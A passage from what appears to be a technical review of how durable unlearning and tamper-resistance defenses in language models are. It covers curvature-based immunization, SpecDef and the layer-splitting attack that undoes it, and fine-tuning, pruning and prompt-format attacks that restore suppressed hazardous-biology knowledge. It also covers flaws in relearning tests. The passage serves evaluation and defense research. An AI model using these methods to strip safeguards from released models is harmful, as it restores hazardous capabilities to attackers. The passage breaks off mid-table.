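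This comes to about 44 steps for k = 10 and about 4,600 for k = 1,000. For large k, it is roughly 4.6 times k. Here k is the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest.

Better algorithms reduce this slowdown. For the best possible method that uses only slopes, the guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of the steepest curvature, so a 100-fold increase in that curvature requires 10 times as many steps instead of 100. Adam gives each weight its own step size, which would remove most of the slowdown in the two-weight example. It helps less when the steep and flat directions each involve many weights.

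#### Raising the condition number

If a large condition number slows training, a developer could try to raise it for harmful data only. Zheng, Bai and colleagues worked out when this is possible in a simple case in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025). The developer releases a linear feature extractor, a matrix θ that transforms the inputs, and an attacker trains a linear classifier on its outputs. If the attacker uses squared error, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is θᵀKθ, where K describes how the attacker's data varies.

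Suppose harmful data has curvatures of 2 and 1 along two features, while ordinary data has curvatures of 1 and 100. An extractor that shrinks the second feature tenfold divides its curvature by 100. The condition number rises from 2 to 200 for harmful data and falls from 100 to 1 for ordinary data. This works because the two datasets vary most along different features. Zheng and colleagues say that no extractor could make one task harder and the other easier if the datasets varied along the same features in the same order.

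They call a model immunized if its condition number on the harmful task is much higher than it would be without the extractor, its condition number on the ordinary task is no higher, and its performance on the ordinary task stays competitive. Their method also worked on deep image classifiers, which the theory doesn't cover. But hazardous and harmless biology share much of their vocabulary and many of their facts, so it may be hard to slow training on one without slowing training on the other.

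#### Steepness and plateaus

The argument for immunization used a standard result for bowl-shaped losses:

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, w* for the best weights and κ for the condition number. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, pointed out that this is only an upper limit on the remaining distance. A large κ makes the limit fall slowly, but the weights themselves can still move fast. In the two-weight example, a model that starts with y already at zero has all its error along the steep direction. It then reaches the minimum in one step, whether k is 10 or 1,000.

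The researchers therefore derived lower limits on the harmful loss that remains after training. Each limit is a gradually shrinking share of the initial loss, minus a term that grows with the squared slopes encountered during training. Large slopes can reduce the limit to zero, in which case it guarantees nothing. Slow training is ensured only when the condition number is high and the slopes are small. A region where the harmful loss is high but nearly level is called a plateau.

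A tester can estimate the local slope by taking one small step of length ρ in the direction that reduces the harmful loss fastest. The loss falls by about ρ times the size of the gradient, so a drop close to zero indicates a plateau. Plateaus are also related to curvature. For a bowl-shaped loss,

½ ‖∇L‖² ≥ σ_min × (L − L*)

where ∇L is the gradient, σ_min the flattest curvature and L* the lowest possible loss. If the gradient has size 0.1 and the loss is still 2 above its minimum, the flattest curvature can be at most 0.0025.

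Nguyen, Le and colleagues built BECON, a defense that trains for both properties, and report that it resisted harmful fine-tuning and relearning of forgotten material. Their theory still assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent. Adam divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so making every gradient ten times smaller hardly changes its steps. A tester who measures a plateau should therefore also check whether Adam crosses it quickly.

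### The same outputs with different curvature

The largest problem with curvature measures is that a developer can change the curvature without changing what the model does. For example, a network might multiply its input by b and then by a, with both equal to 1. Changing b to 1,000 and a to 0.001 leaves every output the same. If the input is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the curvature with respect to a is b², so it rises from 1 to 1,000,000. Gradient descent then needs a step size below about 0.000002 to stay stable. At a step size of 0.000001, another weight whose curvature stayed at 1 would take about 4.6 million steps to reduce its error 100-fold.

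Rosati, Zeng and colleagues generalized this trick in February 2026 and called it spectral deformation. They proved that a network's steepest curvature has a lower bound that grows with the largest singular values of its weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix can stretch its input. Any weight matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V only rotate or reflect. The method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α, producing Σ̃, and inserts an extra layer to compensate:

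(U Σ Σ̃⁻¹ Uᵀ) × (U Σ̃ Vᵀ) = U Σ Vᵀ

The product equals the original matrix, so the outputs change only through rounding. Even with α at a billion, scores on general tests changed by at most about one point.

When researchers applied SpecDef to five layers of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B with α = 10,000, every attempt to retrain it on hazardous biology became unstable within about ten to twenty steps, at all five learning rates tested. Lower learning rates might avoid the instability, but at some point the updates become too small to have any effect. The method also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it changes the curvature of the loss for all data.

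#### How an attacker can undo it

An attacker who recognizes the extra layers can multiply them back together. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also proved that a more general attack works when the change is harder to spot. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n linear layers. For example, an attacker can split a factor of a million into two factors of 1,000, three of 100 or six of 10. The model grows in proportion to k, but the singular values fall much faster.

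The test used a single deformed layer of the unlearned Llama model. The table shows how many training steps the model needed to reach about 60% accuracy on hazardous biology. Without SpecDef or extra layers, it needed 80 steps.

| Layers added by the attacker | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| 1 | 130 | unstable | unstable |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | unstable |
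| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Deforming every layer increases the memory and time the attack needs. On a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the deformed model about four times larger for α = 100,000 and about ten times larger for α = 10 million. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Such increases might deter a hobbyist working with a large model, but not a well-funded group.

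The researchers argue that this limit applies to every defense that works only by slowing convergence, because under their assumptions only the weight matrices can raise curvature without bound. The result doesn't cover defenses that remove information, since rewriting the weights can't restore facts the weights no longer contain.

#### Why slow relearning doesn't prove removal

SpecDef can change how many training steps a model needs to reach a harmful target without changing what the model knows. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of GPT-OSS-20B toward such a target at the same learning rate. The versions gave essentially the same outputs before training, so they had the same knowledge and the same refusals. The unmodified model took 580 steps to reach the target. With SpecDef at α = 1,000, the average was about 16 steps, though at least one of the three runs also badly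 damaged the model's general predictions. At α = 10,000, training became unstable every time.

A moderate increase in curvature can speed up training because it also makes the gradients larger. The researchers used this effect to attack earlier defenses, and it also explains their BERT-Tiny result, in which rescaling cut relearning from 280 steps to 25. High curvature or a large step count could therefore mean that a developer removed the behavior, or only that the weights are scaled in a way that slows training.

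Some methods change both the scale and the content, so either change could be the cause of slower relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes a model's weights with fresh random ones, on the grounds that untrained networks usually have higher condition numbers than trained ones. This mixing also overwrites some of what the model learned, as UNDO does.

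Testers can rule out some of the simpler explanations by merging adjacent linear layers and evening out the scale of the weights before relearning starts. They can also try algorithms that adapt to curvature. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found that three such algorithms failed against SpecDef at high α but easily undid earlier defenses.

### Distance from the original weights

The number of steps that guarantees convergence depends on distance as well as curvature. For gradient descent on a smooth loss, one standard bound on this number grows with the square of the distance between the starting weights and the weights training reaches. If unlearning barely changes a model's weights, they remain close to the original weights, which still contain the unwanted knowledge.

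Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this idea on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They used a range of unlearning methods to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network recognizes a typical airplane even if it never trained on that picture, so forgetting the picture has no visible effect.

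A network retrained without the 500 pictures classified slightly under 50% of them correctly. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level, so by this test they had worked. The researchers then fine-tuned each network for ten passes through the retained data, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for three of the methods, including circuit breaking, but stayed at about 50% for the retrained network. The retained data can't have taught the networks to recognize the forgotten pictures, or the retrained network would have improved too.

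The effect was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on new pictures of the same kinds instead of the retained ones. Familiar training data apparently helps bring back what the network learned alongside it. A common privacy test, which tries to tell whether a picture was in the training data, gave little sign of the failures. For SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, the test was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

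#### Two ways to compare weights

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the L2 distance between each unlearned network's weights and the original's to explain why some methods held up better. The methods that failed had moved the weights only a little. Two methods that held up better, both of which shrink the weights during unlearning, had moved them further.

They also tested linear mode connectivity, which describes whether two networks are joined by a straight path of networks that work well. The weights along the path are

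θ(m) = (1 − m) × θ_original + m × θ_unlearned

for values of m from 0 to 1. If accuracy falls sharply somewhere in between, a barrier separates the two networks. There was a barrier between the original and the retrained network, and also between the original and the more resistant unlearned ones. There was none for SCRUB, so fine-tuning could in principle have returned straight to the original without passing through worse weights.

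The researchers then designed methods to increase each property. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retained data. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights during training. CBFT rewards a high loss halfway along the straight path, which creates a barrier. The first two resisted relearning much better than existing methods on CIFAR-10. CBFT produced the largest barrier but left the weights fairly close to the original, and resisted relearning less well. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance is the more reliable predictor.

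Weight Distortion provided only partial resistance. Training on the retained data alone raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures from 45.75% to 58.59%, while the retrained network's accuracy hardly changed. Results on Imagenette, a set of larger pictures, show the same pattern.

| Network | Forgotten pictures, before | Forgotten pictures, after | All test pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
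| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

SCRUB and Weight Dist Reg looked almost equally poor just after unlearning, and a clear difference between them appeared only after fine-tuning. The more resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so part of their resistance may come from general damage rather than distance.

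Distance didn't predict every result. CBFT resisted relearning poorly on CIFAR-10 but well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance on a network with twice as many parameters, perhaps because the researchers reused settings chosen for the smaller one. They compared about a dozen methods by rank and did not report how strongly distance and resistance were correlated. Still, the methods they built to increase distance mostly resisted relearning, which is better evidence for the link than a correlation among existing methods.

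It is uncertain whether this carries over to language models. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues say that using gradient ascent to increase weight distance has not worked there, because a pretrained model's weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. However, earlier work found that rounding an unlearned language model's weights to fewer bits can restore forgotten knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that unlearning moves each weight so little that rounding returns many of them to their old values. Their far smaller image classifiers didn't recover anything when rounded.

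Distance and barriers can't prove removal, for the same reason that curvature can't. Changing a and b from 1 and 1 to 0.001 and 1,000 moves the weights by about 1,000 without removing anything. A developer can also move the weights far without changing their scale, by shuffling the units within a layer and rearranging the next layer's weights to match. There is usually a barrier between the shuffled network and the original, but the shuffled network gives the same outputs and relearns just as fast.

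## Do the different measures agree?

Two experiments from earlier sections show that a model does not always have a single "depth" of suppression. Different measures can therefore rank models in different orders, and testers can't just use whichever is easiest to run. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues made a model relearn far faster without noticeably changing its outputs, and Jiang and colleagues built models that passed ordinary refusal tests but stopped refusing after small changes to their activations.

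In both cases, the researchers deliberately made the measures disagree. Ordinary unlearning and safety training might not have that effect, and several studies have compared measures on models trained in these ways. They tested hazardous knowledge, refusals, memorized text and image recognition, but not misaligned tendencies.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The largest comparison is *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept eight checkpoints from each method. They also included a TAR model released by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

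Each model was tested with five text attacks, which added either a handwritten passage or text found by an automated search to the questions. Another six attacks tampered with the model itself. One changed the embeddings, one changed the activations at an early layer, one deleted 15% of the weights (pruning), and one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. The other two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one using LoRA and the other updating all the weights. Every attack had to work on any question, so none could succeed by forcing a particular answer.

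The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 0.25, for the checkpoint with the best balance of forgetting and usefulness. ELM trains a model to answer as if it knew nothing about the subject.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
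| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Before any attack, the ELM model did no better than guessing. The best text attack recovered about 30% of the lost accuracy, and the best tampering attack recovered all of it. The methods also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. Circuit breaking looks stronger than RMU under text attacks but weaker under tampering. Circuit breaking and TAR hardly differ under text attacks but are 30 points apart under tampering, although the TAR model often had trouble writing fluently.

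Very little fine-tuning was necessary. A single step on 64 excerpts from papers about non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. (The paper describes all its fine-tuning as taking 16 steps or fewer, but its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.)

#### Three components

Che and colleagues recorded how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's accuracy, then used principal component analysis to find a few combinations of the attacks that account for most of the variation between models. Three combinations accounted for 89%, compared with about 27% if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. The attacks therefore have a lot in common, but they don't all measure a single depth. The first combination separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks.

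The 89% probably describes tampering better than it describes text attacks. The researchers apparently did not put the attacks on a common scale first, so attacks with larger effects would dominate the analysis. On the best checkpoints, the strongest text attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 points, and the strongest tampering attack raised it by 8 to 47.

Text attacks agreed closely with one another, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 across the 65 models. Tampering attacks had more varied and generally weaker correlations, both with one another and with text attacks. Changes to embeddings, changes to activations, pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia correlated best with the text attacks. Pruning and Wikipedia text add no knowledge of hazardous biology, so like most prompts they mainly bring out knowledge the model still has. This may be why their results resemble those of text attacks.

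LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers resembled each other less than text attacks and changes to activations did. Both fine-tuning methods are relearning tests, so even the training needed to restore the behavior is not a single quantity.

The researchers repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, testing compliance with harmful requests. Eight were meant to refuse such requests, and the ninth had been trained to comply with everything. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation, which is less impressive than it sounds because nine models can differ along at most eight components. How well tampering worked was not clearly correlated with how well the five text attacks worked.

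### Fine-tuning as a conservative estimate

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of how well text attacks will work. For each of the 65 models, they compared the better of one LoRA attack and one full fine-tuning attack with the best of the five text attacks. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of the models.

The estimate from tampering attacks is thus an upper bound on how well text attacks do, and often a very loose one. With circuit breaking, the best tampering attack reached 0.66 and the best text attack only 0.28. A developer who knew only the first figure could not tell that text attacks were so much weaker.

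The ceiling is also an observed pattern, not a proven limit, and it failed in several places. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a text attack that most of the researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. In the refusal experiment, fine-tuning matched or beat the text attacks on eight of nine models, and the exception was the one trained to comply with everything. The original Llama model in the table also scored higher under text attacks (0.75) than under tampering (0.71). Nobody had suppressed anything in these two models, so fine-tuning had little to restore, but an optimized prompt could still raise the score a little.

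A more worrying exception is Cascade, a commercial attack that continues over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning followed by a single request was not generally more successful than Cascade, although the results of the two attacks were correlated across the nine models. A ceiling measured with single requests may therefore be too low for users who keep trying over several turns.

Changing the questions also weakened the link. The models' scores on the institute's separate test of hazardous biology had a correlation of 0.64 with their scores on WMDP-Bio. After the researchers allowed for that correlation, the effect of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio was little help in predicting results on the other test. Tampering can help predict how a model will respond to a new attack, but it is less useful for predicting how the model will perform on a new task.

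Tampering results are most useful alongside text attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the success of the strongest text attack, testing each prediction on unlearning methods left out of the fitting. A measure of fit rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average text attack's success. Tampering also takes little compute, since their fine-tuning took at most 50 steps, while the automated searches that used gradients ran the model thousands of times.

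### Steering and relearning from the same starting point

Recovery is hard to compare across methods when some start with lower accuracy than others. Das and Roy (2026) reduced this problem in *Where, What, and How to Forget* by starting from model versions that all scored about 40% on hazardous knowledge. They tested LOCUS, which finds the parts of a model most involved in a capability and weakens the directions in activation space associated with it. They compared it with gradient-based methods that change the whole model and with one that alters internal representations.

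The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge in two ways, by steering activations with increasing strength and by a short period of relearning. Every version recovered the knowledge both ways, though LOCUS generally did so more slowly. But the methods differed little under weak steering, so a tester who used only that would have missed a difference that appeared under relearning.

A separate relearning test shows how large that difference can be. Das and Roy trained unlearned versions of Qwen3-8B on 100 hazardous-biology questions and tested them on others. The original model scored 64.8%. The last column is calculated as if accuracy rose in a straight line between measurements.

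| Method | Before | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps | Steps to reach 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 64.5% | about 15 |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 64.1% | about 19 |
| Representation-based | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 63.8% | about 24 |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 58.4% | about 76 |

Among the first three methods, those with lower accuracy before relearning were less durable. The representation-based version started with the highest accuracy and took the longest of the three to reach 55%.

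Das and Roy also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. In the middle layers, the probes were right about 67–68% of the time after gradient ascent or the representation-based method, and about 31.5% of the time after LOCUS, where chance is 25%. LOCUS therefore does best on probing, strong steering and relearning. But the probes barely distinguished the other two methods, even though one took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the other to reach 55%. A model scoring near chance was also still vulnerable to relearning, since 100 questions raised its accuracy by more than 20 points. Without a reference model, it is unclear how much of that gain was recovery.

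This is encouraging evidence that activation tests and relearning can agree. However, the agreement comes mostly from one method doing best on every test, and the researchers who designed that method also chose the tests.

### Internal change as a predictor of relearning

Steering and relearning both require someone to attempt a restoration. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, instead compared models' internals before and after unlearning. Their main measure starts with how sensitive the model's error L on a body of text is to each weight θᵢ:

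Fᵢ = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

The shift is the size of the change in these sensitivities relative to their original size:

shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖ × 100%

Researchers measured how much 11 unlearned checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B had changed internally on hazardous text, then retrained each checkpoint with the same budget and recorded how much accuracy on hazardous questions it regained. The rank correlation between internal change and regained accuracy was 0.65, so checkpoints that had changed more tended to recover more, and a large internal change was not a sign of durable removal.

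Part of this correlation comes from checkpoints that had lost no accuracy or could not regain what they had lost. Three unlearning methods left the model almost unchanged, with shifts of at most 0.08%, and had not reduced its accuracy. Another three badly damaged the model, shifting its sensitivities on ordinary text by 11–15%, and their checkpoints regained at most 1.2 points. The remaining five regained between 5.9 and 30.2 points.

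Leaving out the three wrecked checkpoints gives a rank correlation of 0.68 across the remaining eight. According to the paper's figures, the shift in those eight has about the same rank correlation with the accuracy that unlearning removed. The shift may therefore reflect how much a method suppressed rather than how easily training can undo it. For example, the checkpoint made with DPO had the largest shift of the eight, 7.60%, but had lost only 9.3% of its original accuracy, so it had little to recover. Dividing the accuracy regained by the accuracy lost would help separate the amount suppressed from the ease of undoing it.

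The positive correlation also contrasts with the image-classifier results of Siddiqui and colleagues, where methods that moved the weights further were mostly better at resisting relearning. The results don't strictly conflict, because the two studies measured different quantities. But a tester needs to know which kind of internal change occurred before treating a large change as evidence for or against durability.

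Ataee and Triantafillou found a clearer disagreement about how selective each method was. For each of 12 methods, they took the shift in sensitivities on hazardous text and subtracted the shift on related text that the model was supposed to keep. They did the same with losses of accuracy. The two differences were essentially uncorrelated (−0.13). DPO, for example, shifted sensitivities on the related text by 17.82% but lowered accuracy on related questions by only 6.6%. The internal and behavioral measures agreed on ordinary text, where large shifts accompanied a collapse in general ability. The shift on ordinary text is therefore useful for identifying a model that resists relearning only because it no longer works.

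### Leftover representations

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten reference image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without one of its ten classes, then used several unlearning methods to make a fully trained classifier forget that class. They compared the unlearned and reference classifiers' activations in the second-to-last layer, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match.

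To test recovery, they trained each network on five pictures from the forgotten class until it recognized 90% of new pictures from that class. The table covers methods that had cut recognition of the class to almost zero. It shows each network's similarity to the retrained networks, with an additional retrained network in the top row for comparison.

| Network | Similarity | Runs that recovered | Passes through the data | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
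|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

SSD and POUR-D support the idea that leftover representations make relearning faster. Both networks differed from the retrained ones by more than the retrained ones differed from each other. Counting only successful runs, SSD needed roughly 0.5 to 0.8 times as many passes to recover as the retrained networks, and POUR-D needed about a third as many.

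However, the amount of mismatch did not predict the speed of recovery. POUR-D's activations were slightly closer than SSD's to those of the retrained networks, but POUR-D recovered faster. Amnesiac's activations were by far the least similar, and it did not recover within the budget. SCRUB recovered fastest but could no longer recognize any other class, so it would fall below any reasonable minimum for usefulness. Even the retrained networks lost much of their accuracy on the other classes, so they are an awkward reference for this test.

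### A memorized secret

In language models, the gap between what a probe detects and what the model produces can be even wider. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small four-layer model to recite one secret sentence and then applied five unlearning methods. Four of them stopped the recitation, but after all five, a linear probe of the activations still identified the secret with perfect accuracy. They also traced the recitation to one of the model's 32 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Editing that head alone cut the probability of recitation to about 0.0001, but the probe's accuracy remained perfect.

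Perfect accuracy on a single sentence is weak evidence by itself, because a probe can recognize the sentence's words without detecting any memory of it. A version of the experiment with nine secrets had a better control, a model that had never memorized them. A probe on that model reached an accuracy of 0.661 at the best layer. Another model, which did recite the secrets, almost stopped after being trained to imitate the control, but a probe on it still reached 0.922.

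A probe can detect traces of text that a model no longer recites, but it can also find little trace of text that the model still recites. Pythia-70M, a small public model, can recite parts of common software licenses. Rupa and Andy trained a probe to recognize memorized passages, including ones outside the probe's training data, and then removed from one layer the direction in activation space that the probe used. The probe's advantage over a control comparison fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer, but the model kept reciting.

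Probe scores can also mislead when accuracy falls below chance. After Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to hide the probed direction, a new probe at the last layer scored 0%, where guessing would score about 50%. The probe misclassified every passage, so reversing its answers would have made it perfect. An auditor who looked only for low accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the information had been erased.

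### A network small enough to trace

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the clearest account of why such measures diverge. The researchers trained a small network to compress 16 inputs into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Four numbers are too few to give every input its own direction, so inputs have to share, and the researchers placed two of them, A and B, at opposite ends of the same direction. They then trained the network to stop reporting B.

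The network calculates each output by adding a constant, called a bias, to a score and replacing any negative result with zero. Suppression had pushed B's total below zero, so the output was zero whether or not B was present. Restoring the old bias, a change to a single parameter, made the output partly reflect the score again and raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. AUROC is the chance that an input containing B gets a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing.

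In that experiment, the part of the network that compresses the inputs stayed fixed. When the researchers let it change during suppression, restoring the same bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe of the four compressed numbers scored 0.511, both about chance. A more flexible probe based on decision trees still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression, but adding a little noise to the compressed numbers reduced its score to 0.502. B therefore appeared absent in the first two tests and present in the third, though in a form that a little noise could hide.

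B's contribution to the compressed numbers shrank mainly because the model was trained on the other 15 outputs. Even when the training objective left out B's output, the contribution shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, because it interfered with reconstructing the other outputs. It did not shrink at all when the researchers set B to zero in the training inputs. So what a developer trains a model to keep can affect how much of the suppressed material remains.

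In one failed attempt at recovery, making negative scores positive also made B's output larger, but that output responded more strongly to A than to B, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. A test that checked only whether the output had returned would have counted this as a success, so any restoration test should also include inputs on which the behavior should not appear.

Samanta and colleagues warn that their results do not show that unlearning in language models works the same way. Their inputs were independent of one another, unlike hazardous and harmless biology, and restoring the bias required a saved copy of its earlier value. The experiment shows that these disagreements can occur and how they arise, but not how common they are in large models.

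### Choosing a substitute

Whether one measure can replace another depends on what the tester wants to know. If people can reach a model only through text, a short fine-tuning attack is a reasonable substitute for a long search for prompts, as long as the developer treats the result as a rough upper limit on what prompts could recover and tests conversations separately. Text attacks are not a safe substitute for fine-tuning. On the ELM model, they recovered less than a third of what fine-tuning could, so they can't be used to judge the risk of publishing its weights.

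Activation attacks can plausibly predict which of several versions of one model will be most vulnerable to prompts. There is much less evidence that they can replace relearning tests, and Das and Roy's results suggest that doing so would require strong steering as well as weak. Probes and comparisons of internal sensitivity are better for deciding which models to examine further. They can reveal leftover information or a broken model, but none of these studies shows that they can estimate how many training steps it would take to restore the behavior.

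Even the better-supported substitutions rest on fewer independent cases than the headline numbers would lead a reader to think. The 65 models all descend from one Llama model, and checkpoints from the same unlearning run resemble one another, so the data points are not independent, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. If they were, one failure among the 65 would mean that the ceiling's true failure rate was probably below about 7%. If only the eight methods count as independent cases, even no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of 31%. For the correlation of 0.65 across 11 checkpoints, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, without accounting for the base model those checkpoints also share.

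For misaligned tendencies, the obvious starting point is the repaired models from the flawed-code experiment. Running activation attacks and repeated prompting on them would show whether either method ranks the repairs in the same order as retraining did.

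## Can scores be compared across models?

Even two scores in the same unit may not be comparable. The studies below tested hazardous knowledge and refusals rather than misaligned tendencies, but the problems they found apply to any restoration test.

In the February 2026 study that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues retrained nine suppressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hazardous biology. (The study calls the base model both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.) They trained each version on 1,020 multiple-choice questions at five learning rates, with three random seeds per rate, and tested it on 255 other questions. They stopped training when accuracy passed 60%, when the model's general predictions broke down, or after 510 steps.

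The table gives the average number of steps for six of the versions at four of the rates, with standard deviations of 15 steps or more. GradDiff trains a model to get worse at predicting unwanted text while still predicting other text well.

| Method | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 ± 181 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
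| RMU | more than 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Representation Noising | more than 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 ± 15 |
| TAR | more than 510 | 126 ± 20 | 66 | 66 ± 25 |
| GradDiff | more than 510 | 223 ± 248 | 70 ± 26 | 50 ± 17 |

Whether GradDiff or TAR looks more durable depends on the learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, GradDiff's score is 223 steps and TAR's is 126. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, GradDiff's is 50 and TAR's is 66.

Neither ranking is reliable. At the lower rate, GradDiff's mean and standard deviation are consistent with two runs that reached 60% after about 80 steps and a third that still hadn't reached it after 510. If that is what happened, two of the three GradDiff runs were faster than the average TAR run. Elsewhere in the paper, apparently with the same settings, GradDiff averaged 126 steps, the same as TAR. At the higher rate, the gap of 16 steps is smaller than either method's standard deviation. Three runs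 per method are also too few to rank methods that are close. If two methods were equally durable, all three runs of one would outlast all three of the other 10% of the time.

An attacker can choose the learning rate, so the most relevant figure for each model is the smallest in its row. That is 66 steps for TAR, 50 for GradDiff and 20 to 30 for the other four methods. Low learning rates exaggerate the differences between models. At 10⁻⁶, ELM took 120 steps and RMU more than 510, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ they took 20 and 23.

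### Runs that never recover

The table above has "more than 510" where the published table has 510, because the researchers stopped at that point. Models that reached 510 had very different accuracy by then. The RMU model averaged 55.8% and the TAR model 30.7%.

Treating the 510-step limit as a measured value also distorts averages. If GradDiff's unfinished run would have needed 2,000 steps, the true average would be about 720 instead of 223. The median would be about 80 either way, because it depends only on the middle run. A tester can therefore report the median, the number of runs that did not recover and the accuracy those runs reached. If most runs fail to recover, the median can only be reported as "more than 510".

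Runs that end because training has broken the model need a separate label from runs in which the unwanted behavior returns. The published table lists 10 steps for SpecDef at every learning rate, but those runs ended because training had become unstable. If the 10 steps were counted as recovery times, SpecDef would wrongly appear to be the easiest defense to undo.

Failure within the limit is also weak evidence that a model would fail under other settings. The strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* reached 47.6% after 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With larger batches, it passed 60% in about 200 steps. The settings suggest that each of those steps used 160 examples instead of 6, so the shorter run probably processed about ten times as many.

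### Durability claims that small changes overturned

Qi and colleagues were the first to show systematically that minor changes to a test can overturn a published claim of durability. They re-tested TAR and Representation Noising, varying one part of the test at a time.

Qi and colleagues first tested how much results varied with the random seed. The original test of Representation Noising presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran the test five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful attack made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks from the TAR paper, which had reported that two failed completely and one raised accuracy on hazardous biology to only about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the most successful run of each exceeded 60%,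 close to the accuracy before suppression. The original figures all fell within the range of the new ones, so they were real results but not the worst case.

Other changes had similar effects:

- **Training program.** A widely used program from Hugging Face, with nominally the same settings, made the attacks on both defenses more reliable.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** The TAR model's first updates were often so large that they damaged it before it could relearn anything. Raising the learning rate more gradually, and lowering it again later, made the attack succeed consistently.
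- **Data.** Training on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored much of the lost accuracy.
- **Prompt format.** An early TAR model scored about 25%, or chance, on plainly formatted questions. The researchers put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. Without any retraining, the model scored above 45%. TAR's developers later released a corrected version that did not have this weakness.

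The choice of seed can also change which of two defenses looks better. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared their BECON defense with Representation Noising under two harmful fine-tuning attacks. The table gives harmfulness scores, where lower is safer.

| Attack and defense | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
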